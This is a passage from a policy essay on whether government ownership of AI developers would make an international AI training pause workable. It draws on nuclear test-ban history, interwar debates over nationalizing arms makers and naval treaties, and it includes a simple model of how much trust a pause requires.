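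Before the Limited Test Ban Treaty was signed, officials expected protests from the Joint Chiefs and, to a lesser extent, the laboratory directors, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963). Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported the treaty in the Senate, while John Foster, by then the director of Livermore, opposed it. The Joint Chiefs accepted it on conditions that included a large program of underground tests, well-funded laboratories and readiness to resume atmospheric tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

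The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty protected people from fallout but barely slowed weapons development. The United States carried out about two-thirds of its nuclear tests after the treaty. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if it banned the most visible training runs but let developers make nearly the same progress by other means.

### Carter's retreat in 1978

President Carter revived the idea of a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1977. The Soviet Union caused the first delay by seeking to exempt the nuclear explosions its engineers were using to dig reservoirs and stimulate gas fields. American officials thought a country could learn about weapons from any such explosion. The chief Soviet negotiator, Igor Morokhov, also ran the peaceful explosions program, according to Leonard (2017), who drew on declassified records. China's tobacco monopoly had a similar conflict of interest when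 its officials joined the tobacco treaty talks. But Soviet leaders could overrule Morokhov, and in November 1977 Leonid Brezhnev offered to suspend the peaceful explosions for three years.

Carter then had more trouble with his own government. Donald Kerr, who ran the Energy Department's weapons program, told Congress in March 1978 that a ban would damage national security and confidence in the stockpile. On May 20 Carter gave up his goal of an indefinite ban and proposed a five-year one. Kerr and the Joint Chiefs said they could accept three years, and by July 11 Carter had agreed. In August Kerr, who became director of Los Alamos the next year, told Congress that the United States should automatically resume testing when the three years ended.

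Agnew and Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, also took their case directly to Carter in a meeting Schlesinger arranged. Agnew later said they spent almost two hours with the president and "turned Carter around". He was probably exaggerating, since the Joint Chiefs also opposed the ban and Carter's political advisers feared it would lose him Senate votes for SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Negotiations on the test ban continued until 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had ruined relations.

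The directors' technical case was also weaker than it sounded. They said nobody could be sure old bombs still worked without tests. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance asked Carter why the laboratories had not been routinely testing old bombs if this mattered so much, and noted that no certified weapon had ever failed to explode. That August, Bradbury and two other experienced weapons scientists, Carson Mark and Richard Garwin, wrote to Carter that inspecting and rebuilding the bombs would keep them reliable. Bradbury and Mark had retired from Los Alamos, so a ban no longer threatened their work.

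Carter's concessions to his own officials weakened foreign support for the ban. In June the Indian prime minister, Morarji Desai, had indicated that India would join a five-year ban that treated every country alike. After newspapers reported that Washington might shorten the ban and permit small tests, Desai wrote that he doubted India could sign. Carter assured him that he would not allow small tests, but did not mention that he had already decided on a three-year ban. A government that weakened an AI pause to satisfy its own laboratory could lose other countries' support in the same way.

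### Gorbachev's halt and the seismometers

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, and invited the United States to do the same. President Reagan refused and continued testing. Many Soviet officers disliked the halt, but Gorbachev extended it several times and the laboratories obeyed. They resumed testing on February 26, 1987, after more than eighteen months in which their American competitors had conducted over twenty tests. State ownership allowed Gorbachev to stop and restart the work without a law or a court case.

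Livermore was then using tests to develop an X-ray laser for Reagan's missile defense program. Teller, by then retired but still influential, sent the White House very optimistic reports about it. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons work, tried to send corrections, but Batzel would not forward them. Woodruff resigned from the post in 1985, and the laser never became a weapon. Any government that relies on its own laboratory to judge whether a secret project deserves to continue runs a serious risk of being misled in this way.

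Other scientists used Gorbachev's halt to work on verification. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to place seismometers near the American and Soviet nuclear test sites. Neither country's weapons laboratories had set up the project. By July, American seismologists were recording near the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. When Soviet tests resumed, the Soviet authorities made them switch off their instruments during explosions, but in September 1987 they recorded chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons there. Their measurements supported the view that a good network inside the Soviet Union could detect very small tests.

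The two governments then ran their own experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear test in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on September 14. Los Alamos provided a method that measures the size of an explosion by how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb. Weapons laboratories could therefore be very good at verification. But the experiment served a 1974 treaty that allowed explosions of up to 150 kilotons, ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, so the laboratories could continue most of their work under it.

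### Research money in return for a ban

Carter had been unable to end American nuclear tests, but in 1992 Congress passed a law that stopped them for nine months, permitted a small number after that, and ended them in 1996 unless another country tested. The United States held its last test on September 23, 1992, shortly before the law took effect. President Clinton extended the halt in 1993 and started a program called stockpile stewardship, in which the laboratories would use computers and experiments to maintain the bombs without nuclear explosions.

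On August 11, 1995, Clinton announced that he would seek a treaty banning even the smallest nuclear explosions. That meant rejecting a Pentagon request for tests as powerful as 500 tonnes of TNT, according to The Independent. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, which opposed Clinton's policy, notes that the Senate had voted 56 to 44 a week earlier to fund the kind of tests the treaty would ban.

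The laboratory directors helped Clinton overcome this resistance. Clinton (1995), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, said he could make the decision because they had assured him that stewardship would work. In return, his administration promised to fund stewardship, maintain the laboratories and stay ready to test. It also reserved the right to leave the treaty if the bombs became unreliable. O'Leary (1995), in *Statement from Secretary Hazel R. O'Leary on President Clinton's Announcement*, said stewardship would sustain the country's base of weapons scientists, engineers and facilities, which was close to what Schlesinger had asked for in 1978.

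The program cost about $4.5 billion a year, which critics calculated was more than comparable work had cost in an average Cold War year. Livermore also got the National Ignition Facility, a laser facility that cost about $3.5 billion, roughly three times the original estimate. The money was partly a bribe, as critics said, but it also paid for a real substitute for tests, which a government that meant to keep its bombs would have needed anyway.

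The support it bought was limited. The directors of the three laboratories, now including Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of bombs, testified to a Senate committee on October 7, 1999. They thought stewardship had a good chance of success but would not guarantee it, and Paul Robinson of Sandia was the most doubtful. Physics World's *US rejects nuclear test ban treaty* (1999) counted them among the treaty's supporters, but Burr's *The Test Ban Challenge* (2010) describes their support as "lukewarm" at best, which fits the testimony better. According to the Arms Control Association, Schlesinger, by then a private citizen, testified that week that confidence in the bombs would inevitably decline without tests and that stewardship would not be fully operational for another ten years.

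The treaty needed 67 votes in the Senate, but on October 13 only 48 senators voted for it and 51 voted against. Only four Republicans supported it, according to the USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999). With the parties so divided, more supportive testimony from the directors would probably not have won the other 19 votes, but their doubts gave senators a respectable reason to vote no. Many who voted no still wanted the testing halt to continue, and it did. The laboratories could accept a halt that a president could end, and they kept their funding.

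### An AI laboratory with customers

In all these episodes, the laboratories stopped when their governments told them to. Their directors had more influence over how long a ban would last, what it would exempt and how much the government would pay the laboratories. A president who nationalized an AI developer should expect its directors to ask for similar terms, perhaps an exemption for medical models or a promise that training would resume on a fixed date.

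An AI laboratory could resume training faster than a nuclear laboratory could resume testing. The United States needed two weeks to resume underground tests in 1961 but almost eight months to resume atmospheric ones. In 1993 Clinton asked only that the nuclear laboratories be able to test again within two to three years. An AI developer that kept its chips running for customers might resume training within days, which would give rival governments a reason to distrust the pause.

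A pause would also cost the government less than a nuclear test ban did, because an AI developer could still earn money from customers using its existing models. Los Alamos had no income from selling weapons, so taxpayers had to fund all the work its designers did instead of testing. Some AI researchers would still leave if they could not train larger models, and they would find other jobs more easily than bomb designers.

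Research money might be a worse form of compensation in AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Stewardship gave weapons designers better simulations, but they could not fully trust a radically new bomb without exploding one. If a government paid AI researchers to experiment on small models during a pause, they might find algorithms that made the permitted training runs much more powerful. MIRI's draft agreement would forbid much of that research, so a government that signed it would have less to offer its scientists. The government could still pay them to work on verification or test existing models, as long as the results did not help build stronger ones.

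Customers would add to the pressure on a state AI laboratory to keep improving its models, because companies that depend on a model usually want a better one. Nuclear weapons laboratories had no such customers outside the government. But unless the government ended public sales, customers would also provide an outside check on the laboratory's claims, which Teller's reports on the X-ray laser lacked.

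Managers' attitudes also matter. Amodei and Altman have publicly asked for a slower pace, which Agnew and Batzel never did, but a government that bought their companies could replace them with people who wanted to go faster. Eisenhower was able to overrule Strauss and Teller partly because he had advisers such as the physicist Hans Bethe, who understood bombs but did not run a weapons laboratory. A government that owned its leading AI developer would need similar advisers, with enough access to the models to check the managers' claims.

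## Did state ownership of arms makers help disarmament between the world wars?

In the 1920s and 1930s, many supporters of disarmament also wanted governments to take over private arms makers. They thought firms that depended on arms sales would always work against limits. Their opponents replied that governments had their own reasons to arm and would still have them after buying the factories. This debate is closer to the question of a pause than present-day calls to nationalize AI companies, which are mostly about who should hold power.

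### The charges against private firms

Article 8 of the Covenant, the League of Nations' founding treaty, called private arms manufacture "open to grave objections" and told the League's Council to advise on how to prevent its evil effects. The Council also had to consider countries that could not make their own weapons, which bought from private firms abroad and had reason to fear a ban. The objection later faded from arms treaties. Arms Control Law's *The Private Manufacture of Arms and its “Evil Effects” under International Law* (2012) pointed out that a new draft treaty on the arms trade did not mention it.

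In 1921 a League commission listed six charges that critics had made against arms firms. Critics said the firms had stirred up war scares, bribed officials, spread false reports about other countries' forces and bought influence over newspapers. They also accused the firms of forming international rings that played countries off against each other, and trusts that raised prices.

The commission did not say the charges were true. A British minister told Parliament that it had only tabulated other people's objections, according to Hansard (1926), the official record of debates. Eight years later the foreign secretary, John Simon, complained that a widely circulated pamphlet had presented the charges as the commission's findings and left out the opposing arguments. Simon read out a passage from the commission's report showing that it had been unable to recommend either abolishing private manufacture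 or a particular way of controlling it, according to Hansard (1934).

Diplomats also came to see that private firms were only part of the problem. The League of Nations' *Progress Report to the General Commission* (1933) came from a committee that dealt with both private and state manufacture. A treaty that covered only private factories would have let governments move production to state factories.

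### The Shearer affair

The most famous evidence against private firms concerned the 1927 Geneva naval conference, where the United States, Britain and Japan met to limit cruisers and smaller warships. An earlier treaty had not limited the numbers of these ships. A few months before the conference, the US Navy had given the three biggest American shipbuilders about $54 million of cruiser work, much of which an agreement would have cut. The companies paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to go to Geneva, where he fed American reporters material against the British position. The conference ended in August without an agreement.

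The public learned of the arrangement in 1929, when Shearer sued the companies for about $250,000 in unpaid fees. He claimed that his work had led to the construction of eight large cruisers and that the failure at Geneva had put a $740 million program for 71 ships before Congress. These claims appear in the Nye Committee's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936). The committee, made up of senators led by Gerald Nye of North Dakota, investigated the arms industry from 1934 to 1936. It found that the shipbuilders were still paying Shearer while he promoted a war scare with England in 1928 and 1929.

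Shearer's account of his own importance is weak evidence, because he was asking for money. The British and American governments also had a serious dispute that he did not cause. Britain wanted about seventy cruisers, most of them small, to protect trade routes across its empire. The United States wanted a lower total tonnage for both navies. It also wanted to be free to build large cruisers with 8-inch guns, because it had few overseas bases where small ships could refuel. Some British ministers, notably Winston Churchill, did not want to promise the Americans equality at all.

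Lord Robert Cecil, one of the British delegates, resigned from the cabinet afterwards because he thought its instructions had wrecked the talks. Yet in 1935 he cited Shearer's efforts when he urged a British inquiry to recommend nationalizing the arms industry, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Arms Industry* (1935). The cabinet's instructions and Shearer's efforts may both have contributed to the failure, but the cabinet had far more power over the result than a lobbyist did.

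The outcome of the cruiser dispute supports that view. Britain and the United States settled it in London in 1930, after both had changed leaders and Britain had reduced its demand to fifty cruisers. Private yards were still building warships in both countries. The scandal had put Shearer out of business by then, which may have helped a little, but the settlement still depended on concessions by the governments.

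State ownership might not have kept Shearer away from Geneva either. He testified that an American admiral had urged him to go, and someone supplied him with secret Navy information. The Nye Committee found signs that the Navy was using the shipbuilders to lobby for its own interests. Admirals who wanted more cruisers would still have wanted them if the government had owned the shipyards.

### How the Nye Committee split

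The Nye Committee's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) found no record of any munitions company helping a proposal to limit arms, and many cases of companies opposing one. It did not find, however, that arms makers alone had started any war. The report also gives an example that matters for verification. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make or export arms. From 1924 the American company du Pont and its British counterpart knew that German firms were making and exporting military powder, but nobody told the State Department. Du Pont's officials explained that the British and German chemical companies had close commercial relations. A government factory would probably have had no such partners to protect.

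All seven senators wanted at least strict regulation. Nye and three others went further and recommended that the government own enough plants to make all its warships, gun forgings, shells and armor plate, and the Army's powder and small arms. The government already built about half of its warships. The four senators left out aircraft because the technology was still changing quickly. By the same reasoning, they might have left AI developers in private hands.

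They argued that companies could easily evade regulation. A 1934 law limited profits on warships to 10 percent of the price, so a yard that spent $9 million on a ship could keep up to $1 million. If the yard also charged the Navy for $900,000 of a merchant ship's costs, it could keep up to $1.1 million, and the Navy would have paid those costs too. Shipbuilders and their suppliers met soon after the law passed to discuss which costs to count. Only auditors who examined all of a yard's work, including its commercial jobs, could have caught such transfers.

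The majority also thought that controlling the companies' foreign dealings would in effect mean managing the companies, which a government could not do well while they stayed private. Inspectors trying to separate permitted from forbidden computing in a private data center would face a similar accounting problem. A government could solve that problem for itself by buying the data center, but foreign inspectors would still have to check the records.

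The other three senators doubted that government ownership would help disarmament. They expected towns with government arms plants to press for full production whether or not the country needed the weapons. Idle capacity also makes each weapon more expensive, which would give officials another reason to keep the plants busy. Directors of nuclear laboratories later asked for tests and steady funding, which gives this argument some support.

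The majority replied that no Army or Navy official had complained of too many weapons from the existing government factories. That was poor evidence, since those officials wanted the weapons. But private companies had the same problem with idle plants and included the cost in their prices. They also disliked competition from government yards so much that they sometimes opposed spending on warships, an accidental check that a state monopoly would have removed. One shipbuilding executive thought it better "to kill the Navy bill entirely" than to let the Navy's own yards do part of the work.

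Congress did not adopt the majority's plan.

### What Britain's Royal Commission heard

Private arms makers were even less popular in Britain. More than eleven million people answered the Peace Ballot, an unofficial national survey held in 1934 and 1935. About 90 percent wanted an international agreement to ban the making and selling of arms for private profit, according to *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*. In February 1935 the government announced a Royal Commission to consider whether Britain should adopt a state monopoly, either alone or with other countries.

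The commission could not force anyone to testify or hand over documents. Two of its members spent a few hours looking through files at Vickers-Armstrong, Britain's leading arms company. A Labour politician told Parliament that they still found a plan to offer a foreign head of state a £50,000 bribe, which was never paid (Hansard, 1937).

Cecil told the commission that arms firms obstructed peace and that governments could not control the trade until they owned the factories. He expected other countries to follow Britain's example, as they had over slavery. Former prime minister David Lloyd George said that rearmament doubled the value of an arms company and disarmament halved it, according to Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial* (2014), a campaign group's history. This was a good reason to distrust the shareholders, but a government that bought their shares would have acquired the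 same financial interest, though a small one compared with its budget.

Supporters of nationalization also thought it would make limits easier to enforce. The Spectator (1934), a political magazine, argued that governments hesitated to cut off arms to countries at war because they did not want to hurt important companies at home. It argued that governments could act together more easily without private manufacturers.

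Christopher Addison, who had run Britain's munitions ministry during the First World War, gave a different reason for a state monopoly. He said that in the first nine months of the war, only the state arsenal at Woolwich had delivered what it promised. By April 1917 the new national factories had made, for £33 million, ammunition and parts that would have cost £42 million from private firms, according to the Auckland Star's *Arms Inquiry* (1935). If Addison was right, a state monopoly would have helped Britain arm faster and more cheaply, which most of the peace campaigners did not intend.

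Some supporters had private doubts. The Trades Union Congress backed a ban on private arms manufacture, but in June 1935 its staff said in an internal memorandum that a state takeover was impractical for economic and political reasons, according to the University of Warwick, which holds the document.

Arms manufacturers denied that they wanted war. Harry McGowan, the chairman of Imperial Chemical Industries, said munitions provided only about 1 percent of its sales. He also told the commission that he had no objection to selling to both sides in a conflict. Aircraft makers depended much more on military orders, and some worked against disarmament. During the disarmament conference of the early 1930s, the manufacturer John Siddeley asked the Air League, which campaigned for British air power, to protect the country's aviation interests, and then contributed to the salary of its new head. But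 *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* concludes that the league did not simply speak for arms firms, since it was often short of money and sometimes turned down their subscriptions.

The most important witness for private manufacture was Maurice Hankey, secretary to both the cabinet and its defense committee. He testified in May 1936, after the entry of German troops into the demilitarized Rhineland in March had interrupted the government's evidence. He said abolishing private manufacture would be "a gamble with the dice loaded against us". According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Armaments* (1936), he told the commission that nearly a thousand firms helped complete a battleship and listed a hundred inventions by private companies. A takeover during rearmament would disrupt all this work. Hansard (1936) records Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin saying that Hankey had spoken for himself but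 that officials in the main departments broadly shared his views.

Hankey's opposition is good evidence that private profit was not the main obstacle to disarmament. He was a public servant who had resisted disarmament proposals for years because he thought they would weaken the country, and he would have kept his job if the government had nationalized Vickers.

The commission reported in autumn 1936 and unanimously rejected a state monopoly, mainly because it thought Britain had to be able to expand arms production quickly in an emergency. Foreign orders kept spare plants and skilled workers busy in peacetime, and civilian factories could switch to military work, as car engine makers were already doing, according to The Spectator's *The State and the Arms Industry* (1936). The commission wanted a minister with power over arms supply, limits on profits, stricter export licenses and enough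 state factories to provide a check on private prices. It also said the state should take over the whole industry if war came.

The commission also thought that an international agreement to limit arms would do the most to reduce the evils of the trade. Campaigners had hoped that governments would nationalize the firms first and then find it easier to agree on limits.

Spare industrial capacity would worry anyone negotiating a pause on AI, because a country with many commercial data centers can move chips from customers to training, much as Britain moved engine factories from cars to aircraft. The private industry that helps a country prepare for war also makes breakout (resuming forbidden work before others can respond) easier. A state monopoly would reduce that risk only if the government kept less capacity than private firms would have.

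The British government accepted almost none of the commission's proposals. The Labour politician who described the bribe counted ten and calculated that ministers had accepted about 1 percent of them. The accepted part was a requirement for individual export licenses for military aircraft. Arming All Sides reports that the cabinet had asked Hankey to decide what to do with the commission's report. Britain created a Ministry of Supply only in 1939.

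### France nationalizes and rearms

France had long argued for abolishing private arms manufacture. Asked why, Hankey called it "a matter of politics", according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *Arms Commission* (1936). In August 1936 Léon Blum's new left-wing government passed a law to nationalize arms production. The government took over several weapons plants, including workshops belonging to Schneider, Hotchkiss and Renault, and grouped most makers of aircraft bodies into six state-controlled companies. Most aircraft engine makers stayed private.

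Less than a month later, the same government approved France's largest peacetime rearmament program. It planned to spend 14 billion francs on the army over four years, although the generals had asked for only 9 billion. The state now owned many of the factories and had removed some private profit from the arms trade, but it wanted more weapons than before.

French firms were slow to deliver military aircraft, producing only about forty a month in 1937. Opponents blamed nationalization and the new forty-hour week, but the industry had also inherited small, old-fashioned workshops, and the air ministry was ordering few planes. Output was several times higher by 1940, after the government placed much larger orders and paid for new machinery. The early delays bear out Hankey's warning about disruption, but they did not help disarmament, because France had not agreed to any limit and was trying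 to build faster.

State control also did not make France a reliable partner in an arms embargo. In August 1936 Blum's government agreed with other countries not to arm either side in Spain's civil war, but it then quietly let some weapons reach the Spanish Republic, which it wanted to win. The Spectator had expected governments to enforce embargoes more willingly once they had no private companies to protect, but a government could also break an embargo out of sympathy for one side.

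The French experience cannot show whether nationalization would have helped disarmament in calmer times. Germany had left the disarmament conference in 1933, reintroduced conscription in 1935 and occupied the Rhineland five months before the French law. By then France had little prospect of reaching a disarmament agreement, so state ownership had little chance to help. Britain faced the same threat and also rearmed, though it left its arms industry mostly private. Fear of Germany evidently outweighed the difference in ownership, but ownership might still matter between governments that were less afraid.

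The Soviet Union is a slightly better test, because its government owned all the arms factories well before Hitler came to power. In 1927 Soviet diplomats proposed complete disarmament, which most other governments dismissed as propaganda. In 1932 Soviet factories built around 3,000 tanks. Soviet leaders feared Japan and the Western powers, so this case has the same problem of a foreign threat, but it shows that a government can arm heavily without private shareholders to encourage it.

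### Warship limits and private shipyards

The most successful arms agreement of the period limited ships that private companies were building. At Washington in February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and battlecruisers. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, and with a few exceptions none of the five could start building another such ship for ten years.

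US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes had opened the conference by offering to scrap thirty American ships, fifteen of them unfinished. Private yards were building more than half of those fifteen. New York Shipbuilding had completed about three-quarters of the battleship *Washington* when work stopped, and the Navy later sank the hull in target practice. Britain cancelled four battlecruisers that it had ordered from private yards weeks before the conference.

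The companies could not prevent this because the governments were their only customers for such ships and wanted to save money. Battleships also took years to build and were almost impossible to hide, so each government could be fairly sure that the others were complying. AI developers are in a stronger position than those shipyards because private customers and investors would keep paying them if the government stopped.

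The conference achieved much less on poison gas. It repeated an existing ban on using gas, which armies had ignored during the war, and did not limit production. The Nye Committee found that chemical companies had opposed controls on their industry and taken an interest in who advised the American delegation. The companies may have had some influence, but gas would have been harder to limit than battleships anyway, because ordinary chemical plants could make it and inspectors could not count it.

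The Washington treaty's weakest point was its treatment of cruisers. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build. Navies soon wanted many cruisers of the maximum size, and shipbuilders were glad to supply them, which led to the dispute at Geneva. A pause that capped the size of individual training runs but not their number might likewise encourage developers to do many runs just below the cap.

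Other countries proved harder to include. *Reduction of Armaments and a Treaty of Guarantee with Regional Agreements* (Levermore, 1922) reports that the League's members asked in September 1922 for a conference to extend the Washington limits to the remaining navies. When naval experts met in Rome in 1924, the Soviet Union, whose shipyards belonged to the state, asked for about 490,000 tons of battleships, nearly as much as Britain had. The request was probably a bargaining position, since the Soviet Union could not have built such a fleet at the time, but the meeting failed.

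The Washington limits on battleships lasted until the end of 1936. Japan ended them by giving two years' notice, because its naval leaders would no longer accept a smaller fleet than Britain's or America's. Private yards stopped building under the treaty, while France's nationalized factories were trying to speed up, but this doesn't show that private ownership helped disarmament, because the countries faced different threats. France in 1936 had a hostile, rearming neighbor, while the countries that met in Washington had recently fought on the same side and could wait without much risk.

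## Would a rival government believe a state that owns its developers?

If a government owned its AI developers, rivals could be more confident that it was able to keep a promise to pause, but they might doubt that it wanted to. Each government would have to decide how far to trust the other's promise, because they would know less about each other than the signatories of the Washington Naval Treaty, who could count each other's battleships.

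### How much trust a pause requires

A trust dilemma is a situation in which each side prefers joint restraint to racing but races if it expects the other to race. The following scores are invented and show how one government might rank the outcomes:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government pauses** | 4 | 0 |
| **Government races** | 3 | 2 |

Racing alone scores lower than a joint pause because even the winner might lose control of its AI. Pausing alone is the worst outcome because the rival gets ahead and the danger remains.

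If the rival complies with probability q, pausing scores 4q on average and racing scores 3q + 2(1 − q), which is 2 + q. Pausing is at least as good as racing if 4q is at least 2 + q, so q has to be at least 2/3. A government with these preferences wants a joint pause most, but it will race if it thinks its rival is only 60 percent likely to comply.

The rival has to be willing to comply and able to make its developers obey. If w is the chance that it is willing and e is the chance that a willing government can make its developers obey, then the chance that it complies is q = w × e. If the rival regulates private developers and both chances are 0.8, q is 0.64, just short of what a pause requires.

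Suppose the rival nationalizes its developers. Its power to enforce a halt rises to 0.98, but money and prestige make it less willing to order one. If willingness falls to 0.70, q rises to 0.686 and the pause becomes possible. If it falls to 0.65, q is 0.637, slightly lower than before.

Ownership therefore makes the promise more believable only if it raises enforcement by a larger factor than it lowers willingness. In this example, enforcement rises by a factor of 1.225, so willingness can fall from 0.8 to about 0.65 before the benefit disappears. A government that already had a 95 percent chance of making private companies obey would gain much less from owning them, and the benefit would disappear if its willingness fell to about 0.78. On these assumptions, ownership would do more for Washington's credibility than for Beijing's.

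A pause requires less trust when cheating is easier to detect. Suppose inspectors have an 80 percent chance of catching a cheat early enough for the honest government to respond, and that responding in time raises that government's score from 0 to 1.5. Its average score when the rival cheats is then 1.2, and the required probability falls from 0.67 to about 0.44. All three versions of the rival would pass. If nationalization made cheating harder to spot and cut the chance of detection to 50 percent, the required probability would be about 0.56, and all three would still pass. Ownership matters most when inspections are weak, because the pause then has to rely on trust.

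### Who answers for a breach

If a private company secretly trained a model above the cap, its government could claim that it had not known, which would be harder if the government ran the laboratory itself. The standard statement of the law on state responsibility is a set of articles adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Under these articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its ministries, armed forces and other organs, even when their officials exceed their authority. It is usually responsible for a private company's conduct only if the company was exercising governmental powers or acting under the state's instructions, direction or control.

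The commission's commentary treats a state-owned company as separate from the state, so the state is responsible for the company's breach only if the company was exercising public powers or the state used its control to bring about the breach. A government-run project would therefore give rivals a clearer legal case against the state than a majority shareholding would.

A treaty can also make governments responsible for companies they don't own. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed that only states should operate in space, while the United States wanted to leave room for private firms. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 allowed private activity but required governments to authorize and supervise it, and made them internationally responsible for it. If a pause agreement copied that rule, no government could escape responsibility by blaming a rogue company.

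A government that owns its AI developers could still deny responsibility for a violation by blaming a rogue scientist instead of a rogue company. Abdul Qadeer Khan ran a uranium enrichment laboratory owned by the Pakistani state, and his network sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In February 2004 he confessed on television and said the government had never authorized the sales. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Many foreign experts doubted that Khan had acted alone, but the US government, which needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda, publicly accepted the explanation.

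Clear responsibility makes a promise more believable only if the government fears the consequences of breaking it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives two reasons why rivals might doubt a promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Both reasons also apply to a promise to pause. First, AI might make a country so powerful that it would no longer care about its reputation, so an aggressive government could behave well until it had the advantage and then break its word. Second, a government's intentions may change, either because new leaders don't share them or because the prospect of dominance changes the minds of the leaders who signed.

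State ownership probably makes the second problem worse, because a new president could replace a state developer's managers within days. Private managers usually keep their jobs through an election, so a company's own commitment to a slower pace might outlast the government that encouraged it. A law that capped training runs would bind a new president more firmly than either arrangement.

### Paying a laboratory to wait

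A rival might also worry about what a state laboratory could do on the day the pause ended. A government can pay researchers who are not allowed to do their main work. Keeping a thousand of them at $2 million each would cost $2 billion a year, about 0.2 percent of US defense spending. They could prepare data, maintain the chips and plan the next training run without breaking a cap on computation, and this work would make breakout much faster.

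Suppose a frontier training run takes three months. If a state laboratory could start one immediately while a private competitor abroad needed three months to rehire its staff, the laboratory would finish as the competitor began.

Private developers can lose their staff quickly. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and within three days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. During a pause, no other company could offer staff at a paused developer frontier work, but they could start their own companies or join a bank or a drug maker. Investors who had paid for rapid growth might also refuse to fund a team that was waiting for permission to resume. A developer with a large income from existing models could keep more of its staff, though its shareholders would still question the expense.

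A state laboratory might be a weaker threat than its budget suggests. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that a nationalized Chinese developer could lose its best researchers and slow down because it had to answer to officials. If so, a government might keep a laboratory ready through years of a pause and then find that its rivals' private companies recovered faster. But foreign intelligence services would struggle to tell whether a laboratory had weakened, and would probably plan for the more dangerous possibility.

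Readiness to restart development would be less of a problem if both sides had it. The writer Jonathan Schell argued in 1984 that countries could abolish nuclear weapons and deter cheating by staying able to rebuild them. Similarly, two governments with equally prepared laboratories would gain little from breaking a pause, provided each quickly noticed when the other restarted. A pause would be dangerous if one government could restart in a week and the other needed months. Negotiators could reduce this difference by limiting the staff and chips that each side keeps in reserve, but foreign inspectors would find it hard to tell researchers held in reserve from those doing permitted work.

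### How each capital sees the other's developers

A government that took over its leading developers might appear to be starting a weapons program. A US congressional commission on relations with China encouraged that interpretation in 2024 when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue that a national project to build superintelligence would force rivals to either steal its results or attack it before it succeeded. Good security would make an attack more tempting because theft would be harder.

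Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think an attack is less likely. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless, but they don't rule it out if an AI system were visibly improving itself very rapidly. They also argue that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence and that people linked to the United States have promoted most of the talk of a race. Neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the early nuclear arms race. A nationalized American project might impose both, and Beijing could then decide that it had to race.

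People can interpret the same events very differently, as they have in the longest public dispute between a government and a developer. Anthropic had deployed its Claude models in classified American systems and had a defense contract worth up to $200 million. It kept its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons even after Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that foreign adversaries might exploit. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures.

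According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts saw Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security once it considers AI strategically essential. A Chinese official could also have concluded that American companies can defy their government, and that Washington might therefore be unable to enforce a pause. Later events made the analysts' view more plausible. By early June the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, was reportedly using Anthropic's most capable model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, and Anthropic's engineers were working inside the agency.

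This is a secondhand account of Chinese opinion, but it fits earlier evidence. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers responded to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company. Those writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, years before the American government discussed owning any AI developer.

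Chinese officials have been equally suspicious of the companies' calls for restraint. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on September 14, 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate about slowing down "fear-mongering". Many in China saw the proposals as an attempt to protect the American lead. Amodei strengthened that impression by asking for a speed limit while repeating that the United States should not sell China advanced chips. On the same day as Guo's remark, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

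Many Americans see Chinese companies much the same way. *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of Chinese AI, argues that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries" between the state, the armed forces and private business. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, described Chinese AI as mainly a state-led effort. That description is partly right, because Beijing has set national goals for AI since 2017, but it leaves largely unclear who decides what an individual company trains.

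The Cairo Review argues that Washington exaggerates how closely China's AI developers are tied to the state. It says the Chinese government steers them through procurement, access to chips and safety rules, but needs private competition to keep them at the frontier. It also finds no evidence that they are deeply involved in China's military industry, whereas American developers work openly with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. But US officials said in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping the Chinese military. The two governments rely on different evidence, much of it secret, so neither is likely to persuade the other by pointing to who owns a company.

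### If rivals already assume state control

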